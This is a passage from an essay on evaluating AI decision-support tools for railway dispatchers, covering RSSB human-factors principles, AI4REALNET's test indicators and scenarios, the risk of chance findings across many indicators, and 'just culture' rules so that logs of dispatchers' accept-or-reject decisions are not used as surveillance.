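- collaborative teamwork between people and AI
- transparency and explainability
- calibrated trust, which means relying on the system neither too much nor too little
- ethical awareness
- proactive organisational readiness, for both the organisation and its people

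The experts interviewed found the principles sensible, but that doesn't show that dispatchers make better decisions with a tool designed this way. Accountability is not one of the seven headings, and the third describes AI as an "active teammate". That comparison is risky because a human teammate can be asked to explain a mistake.

Leach (2026), in *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors*, gives an invented example that is more directly about accountability. A safety officer notices that a station camera system keeps flagging people in hoodies as a risk, and she reports it. An investigation finds that the system has learned to associate hoodies with trespassing, so engineers correct it and the railway keeps checking for the bias. A dispatcher who notices that train 1234 has to wait every evening needs the same freedom to report it, and someone needs to have a duty to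 investigate. RSSB's next step is to apply the principles to real railway cases.

The EU project AI4REALNET has developed more detailed tests. Its progress report to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios covering reliability, adaptability and efficiency. Separate programs simulate failures and cyberattacks to test how well a system recovers, and other protocols measure users' workload, trust and experience.

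Using so many indicators makes a weakness harder to overlook, but it also makes it easier to find a result that makes the tool look good. If a new tool were no better than the old one, and a railway tested 62 independent indicators at the usual 5% threshold, about three would show a difference by chance. The railway should choose the few indicators that matter most before testing.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns in realistic digital environments, including the Flatland railway simulator. The progress report describes protocols and simulated tests but contains no results from a working railway control centre. These tests could help a railway compare tools before buying one, but they can't show whether its own dispatchers will have time to check proposals when a storm disrupts traffic.

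### When the record becomes surveillance

Dispatchers have good reason to worry about a log that times every click. If managers use it to rank them, their safest choice is to accept every proposal, which weakens the review the log was meant to document.

The usual reply is "just culture", an approach best known from aviation. EU Regulation 376/2014, on reporting aviation incidents, describes it as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. The regulation also bars employers from using an incident report against the staff it mentions, with a few exceptions for serious misconduct. EU railway law requires a culture of mutual trust but is less specific, so a railway would have to write its own rules for dispatching records.

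Under such rules, a dispatcher who rejects the overtaking because of the wet gradient, and later learns that the track was dry, has made an honest error and should face no penalty. A dispatcher who clicks "accept" while playing a game has no such protection. If a dispatcher accepts 30 proposals an hour unread because there is no time to check them, the manager who set the workload should be asked to explain, and the dispatcher can cite the log in their defence.

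Line managers could be limited to group figures, while reviewers could open an individual record after a serious incident, with a staff representative present. The software could ask for reasons after a random sample of both acceptances and rejections, so that rejecting a proposal doesn't always mean extra work. Britain's delay rules already advise staff to record roles instead of names. This helps, but if only one person was working at the desk at the time, everyone on the shift will know who it was.

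The same British rules guard against hindsight. Staff may count a local signalling instruction as wrongly applied only if the mistake was clear at the time, even if the instruction later proved unnecessary. A railway could judge rejected proposals the same way.

Just culture binds only the employer. A prosecutor may still be able to obtain the log, and a court can order a software manufacturer to disclose evidence in a product liability case. Someone also has to decide which errors are honest, and staff may not trust a manager to do this if the manager's staffing decisions contributed to the problem. In Germany, the works council has a legal say over technical equipment that can monitor employees' performance, so it could negotiate the just culture rules before the log goes into use.

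The railway could then check whether the rules work by giving dispatchers the same kind of wrong proposals in simulator training before and after the log starts. The second test should follow the same logging rules as real traffic. If dispatchers reject fewer wrong proposals the second time, the railway should reconsider who can see the log and what managers do with it.
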